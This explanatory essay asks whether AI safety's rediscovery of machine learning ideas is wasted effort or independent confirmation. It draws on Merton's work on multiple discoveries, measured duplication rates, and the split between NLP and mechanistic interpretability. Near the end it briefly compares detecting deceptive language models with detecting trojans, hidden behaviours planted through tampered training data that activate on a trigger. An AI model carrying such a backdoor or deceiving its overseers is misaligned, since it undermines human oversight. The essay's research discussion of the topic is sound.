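# Rediscovery between AI safety and machine learning: wasted effort or independent confirmation?

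## What does it mean for AI safety to rediscover an idea from machine learning?

A rediscovery happens when someone independently reaches an idea or result that another person had already reached. This has happened often in the history of science. Around the year 300, Pappus of Alexandria stated a rule for finding the volume of a solid formed by rotating a flat shape, based on the path of the shape's centre of mass. Paul Guldin published the rule again in the seventeenth century, and some historians hold that he found it independently. The rule now carries both names. The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who used the word "multiple" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) for a discovery that two or more scientists make independently, whether in the same year or many years apart.

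AI safety researchers, who worry about serious risks from advanced AI, study the same systems as the much larger field of machine learning, and they have repeatedly arrived at ideas that machine learning already had under other names. Sometimes machine learning researchers arrive at ideas that safety researchers already had. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, has accused safety researchers of reinventing and renaming existing work, and others reply that finding a second route to an idea is valuable in itself. "Reinvention" covers several different things, which vary in how much effort they take and how valuable they are, but both sides tend to argue as if it were one.

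### The two communities

The AI safety community consists of researchers whose stated motive is to reduce serious risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. Many of them know one another through shared forums, funders and training programmes. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profit laboratories, government institutes and universities. Much of their work first appears on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site), on company websites, or as preprints, which are papers put online before peer review.

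Mainstream machine learning is the wider academic and industrial field that builds and studies programs that learn from data. It includes natural language processing (NLP), which deals with text and speech. Researchers in the field publish mainly at established peer-reviewed conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for general machine learning, and ACL and EMNLP for language.

The AI safety community is defined by a motive and the machine learning community by its publishing habits, so the same person can easily belong to both. A doctoral student may take a grant from a safety funder, present the resulting paper at NeurIPS and post a summary on the Alignment Forum. The term "AI safety" blurs the line further. From about 2015, researchers used it broadly enough to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and some later adopted "existential safety" for the narrower worry about catastrophe.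 So when someone claims that AI safety rediscovered an idea from machine learning, it is fair to ask which people they mean and what those people had read.

### Some technical vocabulary

Most of the disputed cases concern neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so people have to investigate what the network has learned.

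The basic unit of the network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function g:

a = g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation. One common choice of g leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero, inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 5 and an activation of 5, while inputs of 1 and 3 give a sum of −1 and an activation of 0. Networks stack neurons in layers, and each layer's activations feed the next. Each input therefore produces a long list of activations at each layer, and most attempts to understand what happens inside a network start from these lists.

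A feature is a property of the input that a network's activations track, such as being in French or in the past tense. Sometimes a single neuron tracks a feature. More often, the feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and researchers measure its strength by taking a weighted sum of their activations. Interpretability is the study of what networks represent and compute internally, including features. Much of it relies on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the text from a network's activations.

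The last term, baseline, is less technical but matters more for arguments about reinvention. A baseline is an existing, usually simpler method that researchers compare a new one against. For example, a new technique that picks the right answer 90 per cent of the time is less impressive if a ten-year-old method gets 92 per cent on the same data. Researchers who do not know about the older method cannot make this comparison.

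### Four things that people call reinvention

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the kinds of rediscovery. Suppose that in 2017 language researchers trained a probe to tell past tense from present, and found that it worked best on activations from the middle layers of their network. Some years later, a safety team that has never seen their paper starts working on probes.

The team might find the same result again. For example, it might probe a newer network for tense and find that probes work best on the middle layers. Because the network is different, the team has also replicated the 2017 finding, though without knowing about it.

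A safety paper might also reintroduce an existing method under a new name. For example, a team might train a classifier on activations to separate true statements from false ones and call it a "belief reader". One can test this by writing the old and new procedures as code and checking whether anything but the names differs. If nothing does, the method is old. The finding about truth may still be new, so critics who look only at the method and defenders who look only at the result will be arguing about different things.

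A third possibility is that the team reframes a known idea, restating it in new terms that change what people notice or test. If the new terms lead to no new observation or experiment, the team has only renamed the idea. The language researchers had asked which grammatical properties a network represents, while the safety team asks whether a network's activations can contain an answer that its output contradicts. Both groups read information from activations, but the safety team has a reason to look for inputs on which the probe and the output disagree. Researchers interested in tense had little reason to collect such inputs.

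Another case is the loose anticipation that people recognize only in hindsight. For example, an essay from 1991 might remark in passing that a network may contain information its outputs don't reveal. That remark would have given readers at the time nothing to build, but a reader who already knows about probes would see the whole research programme in it.

In the opening essay of the enlarged edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1968) distinguished three degrees of resemblance between an earlier idea and a later one. He used "rediscovery" only for cases where the two are identical in substance or serve the same function. In an "anticipation", the earlier idea overlaps with the later one, but the earlier author did not focus on the same implications or draw them out. In an "adumbration", the earlier author only dimly foreshadowed the later idea and followed up almost none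 of its specific consequences.

The second finding about tense and the method behind the "belief reader" are both rediscoveries on that scale. The 2017 paper anticipates the question about hidden answers, because it contains a way to ask the question but not the question itself. The 1991 remark is an adumbration. Reframing is not on the scale, because Merton's terms describe how much of an idea the earlier author had, while "reframing" describes what the later author did with it. A researcher can reframe an idea while knowing where it came from.

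Merton thought that historians of ideas erred mostly by seeing continuity where there was none. He warned that a historian who counts any degree of likeness as anticipation ends up writing the mythology of ideas instead of their history. In a 1916 address that Molinsky examines in *Quotations in Context*, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead remarked that "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." Stating an idea in passing is much less than establishing it. Anyone who accuses a safety paper of repeating a predecessor (the earlier work that a later idea repeats in whole or in part) should therefore explain what a reader could actually have done with the earlier work, such as run the procedure or predict the result. Merton gave more weight to later authors' own reports that somebody got there first, even though they have every reason to wish otherwise.

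### Degrees of independence

Even a close resemblance between two pieces of work does not establish whether the later researchers borrowed from the earlier work. To judge that, we need to know what they had access to, and a four-step scale covers most cases. The examples below all assume the same hypothetical 2017 paper on probes for tense.

1. *Knew and cited.* A student reads the paper, applies its probe to a new network and credits the authors. This is ordinary cumulative research, and nobody has rediscovered anything.
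2. *Knew and did not cite.* An engineer hears about the probe in a seminar, builds something very like it two years later and leaves the paper out of the references. She may be hiding the debt, or she may have forgotten where she got the idea. Either way it is not a rediscovery, though readers will probably take it for one.
3. *Could easily have known.* A team has never heard of the paper, but the paper is free online and an afternoon's search would have turned it up. The team has made a real rediscovery, and an avoidable one.
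4. *No practical access.* The 2017 group worked inside a company that kept the paper confidential. A second team gets the same result, and no amount of searching would have spared it the work.

An outsider usually cannot tell the engineer in the seminar from the team that never searched, because the only visible sign in both cases is a missing reference. Old drafts, messages or a candid author can settle the question, but critics seldom have any of these when they make the charge. "Easily" is also vague. A paper may be readily available online, yet people who do not know its field's term for the idea may still be unable to find it. These disputes are often about how hard a team should have searched, and reasonable people disagree about that.

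Another limit of the scale is that it measures access to the predecessor, and two teams with no access to each other can still have a good deal in common. Merton argued that scientists far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and that the researcher who works truly alone is a fiction. He thought discoveries become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are focused on the problem. Machine learning fits that description fairly well, since groups on different continents can download the same network and test it on the same dataset. A paper, tool, dataset or assumption that both teams rely on is a shared source. If a shared dataset has a flaw, both teams may get the same result because of that flaw.

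### Two verdicts

One argument that rediscovery is wasteful is that it uses up scarce research time. Many safety researchers expect dangerous systems within years, and there are few of them compared with the wider field. If a team spends six months on something it could have learned from a week of reading, it loses nearly all of that time, and it may also miss what the earlier group later learned about where the method fails. Giving the idea a new name makes this worse, because newcomers who search for the new term find only the recent papers and start with a poorer understanding of the subject. The original researchers also lose out when the later paper gets all the citations, which help decide who gets jobs and grants, and they then have little reason to cooperate with the community that overlooked them.

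Merton found an example in his own discipline. Scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the idea that multiple independent discoveries reveal something about how science works, and Francis Bacon had set down parts of it about 350 years earlier. Yet the idea seemed, in Merton's phrase, "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". The example shows that people can arrive at an idea many times without advancing it, but not that the repetition held them back. Merton mostly blamed scholars' reluctance to examine a subject they found painful, and he observed that few scientists stay calm when they learn that their own best work is "only" a rediscovery.

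Rediscovery can also count as independent confirmation. When two groups reach the same result without contact, the result is less likely to come from an error in one group's code or an odd choice in its data, because the other group would have had to go wrong in the same way. The first group cannot get this evidence by rechecking its own work. Rediscovery also makes a finding less likely to be lost. A company may close a project or keep a result secret, and readers may overlook a sound paper, but a finding with two origins can survive the loss of one. Merton similarly thought that independent discoveries of the same thing help confirm that it is true and make other scientists likelier to take it up promptly, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an overview of his work.

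His claim that discoveries become nearly inevitable can support either side. If someone was bound to make the discovery soon, any particular team could have spent its months on something else, which favours the charge of waste. But the discovery was bound to happen only because several teams were looking, and telling all but one of them to stop would have made it less certain.

Whether a rediscovery is wasted effort or independent confirmation depends on what the second group repeated, how much it could have known, what the two groups shared, and how soon anyone noticed. Suppose two teams find within the same month, on different networks and with different data, that the middle layers encode tense. The second team has wasted little effort, and the finding is much better supported than before. Suppose instead that a team revives the 2017 probe under a new name after other researchers have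 published its weaknesses, having skipped the search that would have revealed them. The team has learned only that the probe runs, which nobody doubted, and anyone who adopts the method from its paper will have to find the weaknesses again.

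## How often do scientists reach the same idea independently?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), and sunspots (four observers, all in 1611). Merton thought their article, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", did much to establish in sociology the idea that discoveries become nearly inevitable in the right conditions.

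Merton then built up his own collection, which had 264 cases according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). The same paper reports that the largest collection to date, by Dean Simonton, reached 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand. Merton also went further than Ogburn and Thomas. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he proposed that multiples are the normal case and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. He held that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Merton still left room for genius, since he thought that a genius does alone what a considerable number of lesser scientists would eventually have done between them.

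The theory is hard to test. If only one person makes a discovery, a defender can reply that its publication stopped others from making it independently. This is often true, since researchers who have read about a result have little reason to rediscover it. But if that reply is always available, no number of solitary discoveries can count against the theory.

A list of multiples doesn't show how often they occur, because it leaves out the discoveries made only once. Ogburn and Thomas's 150 cases might be a large share of the discoveries of the previous few centuries or a tiny one. To get a rate, one would have to count how many discoveries in a full set had a second discoverer. Merton recognized part of this difficulty. He wrote that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others worked on it and failed. Without that number, nobody can say how many people have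 to work on a problem before a solution is close to certain.

### Did the discoverers find the same thing?

The lists also depend on someone's judgement that two discoveries match. Ogburn and Thomas admitted this was their most serious difficulty. They counted both Kant and Laplace as discoverers of the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, though they noted that Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino and Harvey had contributed such different amounts.

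The number of independent discoveries can depend heavily on which findings are judged to be the same idea, as the conservation of energy shows. In 1959 the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn treated it as a simultaneous discovery by twelve pioneers. Bowler and Morus (2020) point out in *The Conservation of Energy* that these scientists described their findings in different ways, and that the conserved quantity came to be called "energy" only late in the period. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued in print that heat does work in a steam engine by passing from a hot body to a cold one, as water does work by falling, and that none of the heat is used up. James Joule also studied how heat relates to work, but he concluded in the 1840s that heat is used up because it turns into motive force. He measured the rate of exchange by letting falling weights drive a paddle wheel in a container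 of water.

The pioneers may not have been very independent, either. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, expands Kuhn's list of twelve to twenty and concludes that nearly all of them had met some of the others or knew their relevant work. In particular, Julius Robert Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were far better known than historians had recognized. Kuhn's twelve cases may therefore include fewer than twelve independent discoveries.

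Mathematics allows a stricter comparison. *Re-inventing Willis*, a study of repeated discoveries in mathematics and statistics, counts a rediscovery only when someone finds the same thing in the same way. One of its cases is the branching process, a model in which each individual leaves a random number of descendants. Bienaymé and Cournot described it in the 1840s, followed by Galton and Watson in the 1870s for surnames, Fisher in 1922 for genes, Flory in 1941 for polymers, and Hawkins and Ulam in 1944 for nuclear chain reactions. People in these separate fields derived the same model again, even though the earlier result had been in print for decades.

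### Attempts to measure a rate

To estimate how often independent discovery happens, rather than list known cases, researchers need a population of projects and a rule for deciding when two of them match. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts, with results from about 0.02 per cent to about 5 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the matching rule.

In the spring of 1966, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 63 per cent said that someone had anticipated their work at least once. When asked about their current project, 1.2 per cent said that this had already happened. Clancy assumes that the respondents were halfway through their projects on average, which doubles the figure to roughly 2.5 per cent per project. At that rate, a scientist who takes on 40 projects has about a 64 per cent chance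 of being anticipated at least once, which is close to the 63 per cent in Hagstrom's survey.

Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same work. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a database instead. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to an archive called the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure secret until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload structures of the same protein before either is released, neither can have copied the other's finished work. Hill and Stein called this a race, and treated two proteins as the same if the archive's comparison found their amino-acid sequences at least 50 per cent similar.

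In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of an enzyme joined to its partner protein on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded its own on 3 April. Irvine's structure came out in June, while the Leiden paper was still under review. The Leiden team then compared the two structures and found the position and orientation of the partner protein "essentially identical".

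Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 per cent. About half of those projects came first in their race, so a project's chance of losing one was about 3 per cent. (Clancy quotes a similar figure from a 2020 version of the work, in which 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.) The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed, on average, that the risk of losing a race was 25 per cent, which is a good reason to distrust researchers' impressions of how often they duplicate one another. Hagstrom's figure is less affected by this problem because he asked about something that had already happened.

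The protein figure is the most reliable of these measurements because the archive is nearly complete and includes work that never reached a journal. It still leaves out a lot of overlapping effort, since it counts only cases where both teams finished. In a further sample, Hill and Stein compared 979 teams that had uploaded before a rival's structure came out with 1,778 that had collected their X-ray data by then but not uploaded anything. Counting those unfinished projects would raise the rate considerably.

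Most fields have nothing like a protein sequence to compare, so researchers have looked for matching words and citations. Painter and colleagues, whose work Clancy describes, searched papers in evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical words that were new to the field. A new word usually meant a concept borrowed from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that authors used again in a later year, 197, or 5.6 per cent, appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers shared an author, and two people can use the same word for different purposes, so Clancy thinks the true figure is closer to 2 to 3 per cent.

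Michaël Bikard used a much stricter rule. He searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited side by side in the same parentheses, and found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers. That is less than 0.1 per cent, but his method could detect a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and he could read the full text of at least three papers citing both. Hill and Stein add that it misses cases where one team received most of the citations or the other team gave up.

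Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 American law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, so the patent office had to rule when two applicants claimed substantially the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected 1,329 such rulings from 1998 to 2014. Even if every ruling involved a true double invention, Clancy calculates a rate of 0.02 per cent, based on about 6.3 million successful applications.

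All these studies except Hagstrom's count discoveries made at nearly the same time, whereas the complaint about AI safety is usually that somebody had the idea years earlier. Patent records provide some evidence about these later rediscoveries. Over roughly a decade, about 14 per cent of a large sample of American patents were used to reject another application as unoriginal. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and proceed, and Clancy estimates that at most 8 per cent of patented inventions were reinvented outright, or about 0.8 per cent a year. He puts little weight on the number, because some applicants were knowingly adapting an existing patent and other inventors had dropped their idea after searching the records.

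A change in patent rules allowed a more direct test of whether access to earlier work prevents reinvention. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues compared applicants from just before and just after the change, and found that earlier publication cut the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. So some inventors had been repeating work because they couldn't see it, but most of the overlap continued after the change.

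### From a yearly chance to twenty years

Clancy uses the rate of simultaneous discovery to estimate what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea. Suppose that the chance of someone else publishing it is p in any year, and that p stays the same. The chance that nobody has published it after t years is then

(1 − p)ᵗ

If a missing idea had a 2.5 per cent chance of being found each year, about 60 per cent of such ideas (0.975²⁰) would still be missing after 20 years, so rediscovery within that time would be far from inevitable.

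| Chance per year that someone else finds the idea | Still not found after 5 years | Still not found after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |

The first row uses Clancy's rough figure for patents. The others show how much the answer depends on the yearly chance of rediscovery, which nobody knows well. If a project takes two years, for example, a 2.5 per cent risk per project is only about 1.25 per cent a year, and 78 per cent of ideas would remain unfound after 20 years. The yearly chance could also rise as other researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on to other topics.

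A larger problem is that an average hides the differences between ideas. Suppose one idea in five has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year and the other four each have a 0.625 per cent chance. The average is still 2.5 per cent, but after 20 years someone has found 88 per cent of the first group and only 12 per cent of the second. That leaves 73 per cent of all the ideas unfound, compared with 60 per cent if every idea had the average chance. Merton would then be nearly right about the famous discoveries but wrong about most of the others.

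### Why important ideas repeat more often

Evidence from research on proteins suggests that scientists are more likely to race each other on promising projects. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone solved its structure, using facts such as how many papers already discussed it and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins at the 90th percentile of that scale were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th. Hill and Stein argue that scientists can see which projects offer the largest rewards and put more effort into starting them, so more teams end up working on the same protein. The measure uses only information from before the work began, so a burst of attention after the discovery can't account for the result.

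Fame biases the historical lists in the same direction. Celebrated discoveries are the ones that attracted several teams, and historians study them closely enough to notice the second discoverer. Ogburn and Thomas could therefore fill their list easily even if most scientific papers were never independently duplicated.

The number of discoverers per discovery also varies more than a simple model of chance predicts. Merton's approach suggests a Poisson distribution, in which every potential discovery attracts the same average number of successful discoverers, λ, and the share with exactly k of them is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. With an average of one, about 18 per cent of discoveries would have exactly two discoverers, but fewer than one in 200 would have five or more. Li and colleagues found a much longer tail of discoveries with many discoverers in Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, data from the Protein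 Data Bank, and a new set of 12,564 influential papers. Large differences in how many people pursue each idea would produce a tail like this.

Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but their data support this less well. They grouped papers as multiples if each had displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old one. Two papers can displace the same work without being independent. For example, Li and colleagues credit Franklin and Gosling with proposing the double helix independently of Watson and Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results. Their index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that if one of two matching papers cites the other, the index treats the citing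 paper as ordinary follow-up work. And because Li and colleagues began with successful papers, they have no count of the problems that people worked on but nobody solved.

Many scientists will work on the same idea only if they recognize its importance in advance. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those that turn out to matter but didn't look promising, because few people are working on them and a long time may pass before anyone tries again.

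### What happened when communities lost contact

If discoveries were close to inevitable, two scientific communities that stopped communicating would keep making much the same ones. The First World War was a partial test of this. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists from the two sides largely stopped meeting at conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in work that Clancy summarizes, found that the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent.

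They then compared the titles of scientific papers, translated into English, by the topics their words belonged to. They measured each paper's similarity to the five closest titles from its own side and the five closest from the other side. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to the nearest German titles as to the nearest American ones. During the war, the two sides' titles became less similar each year. The gap stopped growing when journals began to circulate again, but it did not fully close. Titles are a crude measure, since they reveal a paper's topic and not its result, and governments at war also wanted different things from their scientists. Still, the comparison shows no sign that the two groups made the same discoveries in the same order.

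The Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians largely apart for decades. Borjas and Doran studied what happened to American mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematicians could move and publish freely. The two countries had developed different strengths, partly because of individual mathematicians. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow from the 1930s whose students included Vladimir Arnold, and Americans did far less work in the areas these men opened up than the size of American mathematics would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

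Soviet and Western scientists also duplicated some of each other's work. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow separately proved what is now called the Cook-Levin theorem. It founded the study of NP-complete problems, a large family of computing problems that are all easy if any one of them is. Although Americans began to cite Soviet papers much more after the Iron Curtain fell, the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little, which one wouldn't expect if each side had lacked most of what the other knew. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed it anyway, or that both sides may have found them independently. We can't tell which from the available evidence.

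### What to expect from two AI communities

AI safety researchers and mainstream machine learning researchers are much less isolated from each other than scientists on opposite sides of a war. They share textbooks, software and models, which should make duplication more common, because a new model or tool makes the same next experiment possible for both groups at once. Duplication should be most common on problems that both groups recognize as important, such as working out what a network's activations represent. They should diverge more on questions that only one group has a reason to ask, and where a few influential people have trained many of the others, as Kolmogorov did in Moscow.

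However, the measured rates are not enough to predict how much duplication to expect between AI safety and machine learning. The 3 per cent chance of losing a race comes from a field in which everyone reads the same journals and stops once a rival's structure appears. If two AI communities read different papers, publication in one does less to stop work in the other, and rediscoveries can keep accumulating for years after the first paper. The branching process may describe that situation better than the Protein Data Bank data.

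Earlier sharing of results pushes the rate down in AI. Structural biologists are unusually secretive, and 80 per cent of those Hill and Stein surveyed rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. AI researchers often post preprints as soon as they have a result, so a team that is paying attention can learn of a rival early and change course. Many machine learning projects take months, and a great many people may be working on a popular question, so a yearly chance estimated from protein structures or 1960s chemistry has no obvious equivalent in machine learning.

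The rule for deciding whether two papers match would be the hardest part to carry over. A protein has one shape, and a computer can check whether two teams studied the same one. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage may use such different methods and settings that the first doesn't really scoop the second. Papers about what a network "knows" or "wants" are closer to the economics case. Researchers would find rediscovery almost everywhere if they counted any loose similarity, but might find very little if they required the same procedure and the same result. To estimate a rate for AI safety, they would have to fix the rule first and then apply it to a random sample of papers, including those that nobody has accused of reinventing anything.

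## How did two communities come to study language models separately?

The best-documented case of AI safety and machine learning working in parallel is the study of language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text. Around 2016, researchers in natural language processing began studying what these networks represent. In 2021, people with a different background, many of them worried about catastrophic risk, began studying the same networks and asked many of the same questions, often without having read the earlier papers.

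*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a detailed history of the split. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published NLP interpretability work by 2019, so they write as members of the older community. Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two leading figures in the newer community, gave them feedback.

### Two starting points

In the early NLP papers, researchers mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and looked for traces of grammar in their activations. The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses components called attention heads to combine information from different words in a text. Transformers soon beat other designs on most language tasks, and many more people wanted to know how they worked. The first BlackboxNLP workshop was held in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics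 (ACL). Two years later, the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

These researchers also learned to distrust some of their own methods. By 2019, several studies had found that badly designed probing experiments seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A probe's success could therefore reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the network represented. Researchers disagreed about whether attention patterns explain a model's output, and whether anyone can understand a large network one neuron at a time.

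Mechanistic interpretability began with networks that classify images. In March 2020 Olah and other researchers at OpenAI started the Circuits thread, a series of online articles about these networks. They tried to work out what individual neurons detect, such as a curve, and how the weights between neurons combine simple detectors into complex ones. A group of connected components that performs a task together is a circuit.

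Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Saliency maps dominated interpretability in computer vision at the time, though researchers were starting to doubt them, so the new approach was a real departure in that field. Few vision researchers had much reason to follow language research. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

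Several of the Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they switched from images to language. One of their best-known discoveries was the induction head, which helps a transformer continue a repeated pattern. In the text "A B C A B", for example, an attention head in an early layer marks each position with the item that came before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the second B, the induction head uses this mark to find C and raises the probability that C comes next.

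NLP researchers had already described attention heads with predictable behaviour, but this account explained how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it excited the older NLP community. They also argue that the goals and methods of mechanistic interpretability were new in computer vision but continued an existing field once the researchers moved to language.

### What kept the groups apart

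Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. From 2021, a training programme called MATS brought in people who wanted to reduce risks from AI. They learned the subject from one another, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. They posted few preprints and submitted little to conferences.

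Some of the separation was deliberate. Part of the safety community opposed publication because a better understanding of neural networks might help companies build more powerful ones. The worry grew when people suspected that H3, a new design for language models, had drawn on interpretability findings. Others wanted to decide case by case, weighing how much a finding would help safety against how much it would speed up AI development. Another camp wanted more contact with academia.

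Forum posts are easy to read but hard to find with the tools academics use. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science, a large database of research papers, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". The search found 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They point out that the database omits blogs and forums, and that many people who do closely related work don't use the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that safety researchers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many NLP researchers didn't know the forums were discussing the subject.

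The obstacle in the other direction was mostly what newcomers read. Terms and explanations were scattered across many papers, and Nanda wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to give beginners a canonical source. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, found that the most accessible introductions were still blog posts and lists. Such guides save a beginner months, but the popular ones often began their accounts of language models in 2021 or 2022. Someone who relied on them would have missed the first five years of NLP interpretability, including the arguments about probes.

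The two groups also preferred different conferences. When safety researchers began to publish formally, they chose general machine learning conferences or started their own workshops. The ACL's former restrictions on preprints put some of them off. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly invited them to submit to ACL venues, and BlackboxNLP's 2023 workshop held a panel on the divide. There, Nanda conceded that his community had made little effort to reach specialised NLP venues.

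On the four-step scale of independence, much of the older work falls under "could easily have known". ACL papers are free online, and a safety researcher who searched for "probing" would have found dozens. Searching was harder for NLP researchers, because they first had to learn that the forums mattered.

By 2022 it was hard to say what made work "mechanistic" other than who had done it. In a popular guide from that year, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors' backgrounds because methods no longer distinguish the papers.

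### The accusation of reinvention

The disagreement became public in 2023, as more safety researchers submitted papers to conferences. Belinkov complained that one paper on reading and controlling models through their internal representations ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, defenders of mechanistic interpretability replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for much of this history, so the two accounts aren't independent.

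Stephen Casper made a more detailed accusation the same year, addressed to the safety community. He argued that safety-minded interpretability researchers worked in a small number of places, knew each other personally and concentrated on a few approaches. A 2022 survey he co-wrote covered interpretability methods in 21 subsections. Only one was about circuits, and only four drew substantially on work by the safety community. Casper had often heard people in that community tell junior researchers to read little and get started on a project. He agreed that nothing replaces practical experience but thought this advice produced blind spots.

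Casper claimed that the community had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of research. One of his examples was mainly about names. Collin Burns and colleagues had trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, using pairs of opposed statements instead of human labels, and called the method "contrast-consistent search". Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been clearer, because the classifier was a probe, and noted that they hadn't engaged with the literature on probing. He described these objections as nitpicks.

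A more ambitious example was the whole project of explaining networks as algorithms, which requires a researcher to write down a candidate algorithm and then test whether the network follows it. Casper compared the writing step to program synthesis, the branch of computer science that tries to generate programs automatically, for instance from examples of inputs and outputs. Specialists in program synthesis know that their methods fail on large problems. Casper thought safety researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks so simple that a person could write the program by hand. He wanted them to look at existing techniques for converting networks into decision trees or short programs.

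Casper also compared deception with trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data. A trojan stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. Casper considered detecting deception almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, but he acknowledged that many safety researchers knew of the connection and were already working on trojans. He made a similar complaint about research on superposition, which he thought repeated older work done under other names.

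### What the critics of Casper replied

Several readers agreed with him, and one saw the same habit in research on teaching AI systems human values. Others thought he was using "reinvented" too freely. One accepted that safety researchers might benefit from studying program synthesis, but said this didn't mean they had reinvented it. Another pointed out that almost any scientific model, such as a set of equations for the movement of the stars, could count as a program. The objection seems right. In Merton's terms, the program synthesis literature was at most an anticipation, because a reader in 2020 would have found a useful warning and some techniques to try, but no account of how a transformer works.

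The comparison with trojans drew a similar response. A trojan detector looks for behaviour that changes sharply when a certain cue appears. A deceptive model's behaviour may not change so sharply, and whether we call the model deceptive depends partly on how we judge its reasoning.

Other critics accepted the overlap but saw little harm in it. One said that research groups often have different names for the same idea, and that academics always complain about someone failing to cite their favourite paper. This critic thought separate terms were harmless if each group knew about the other's, and might even preserve useful differences in perspective, but that harm came when a group wasted effort because it was cut off. To prove that this had happened, the critic said, Casper would have to produce an earlier paper that made the same points with similar experiments.

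Casper answered that he was less concerned about missing citations than about confusion and redundant work, and that the terminology had confused him too. He had good evidence that safety researchers often failed to discuss related work, but his examples were much weaker evidence that they had repeated particular experiments. Estimating how much time they lost would require evidence of that repetition.

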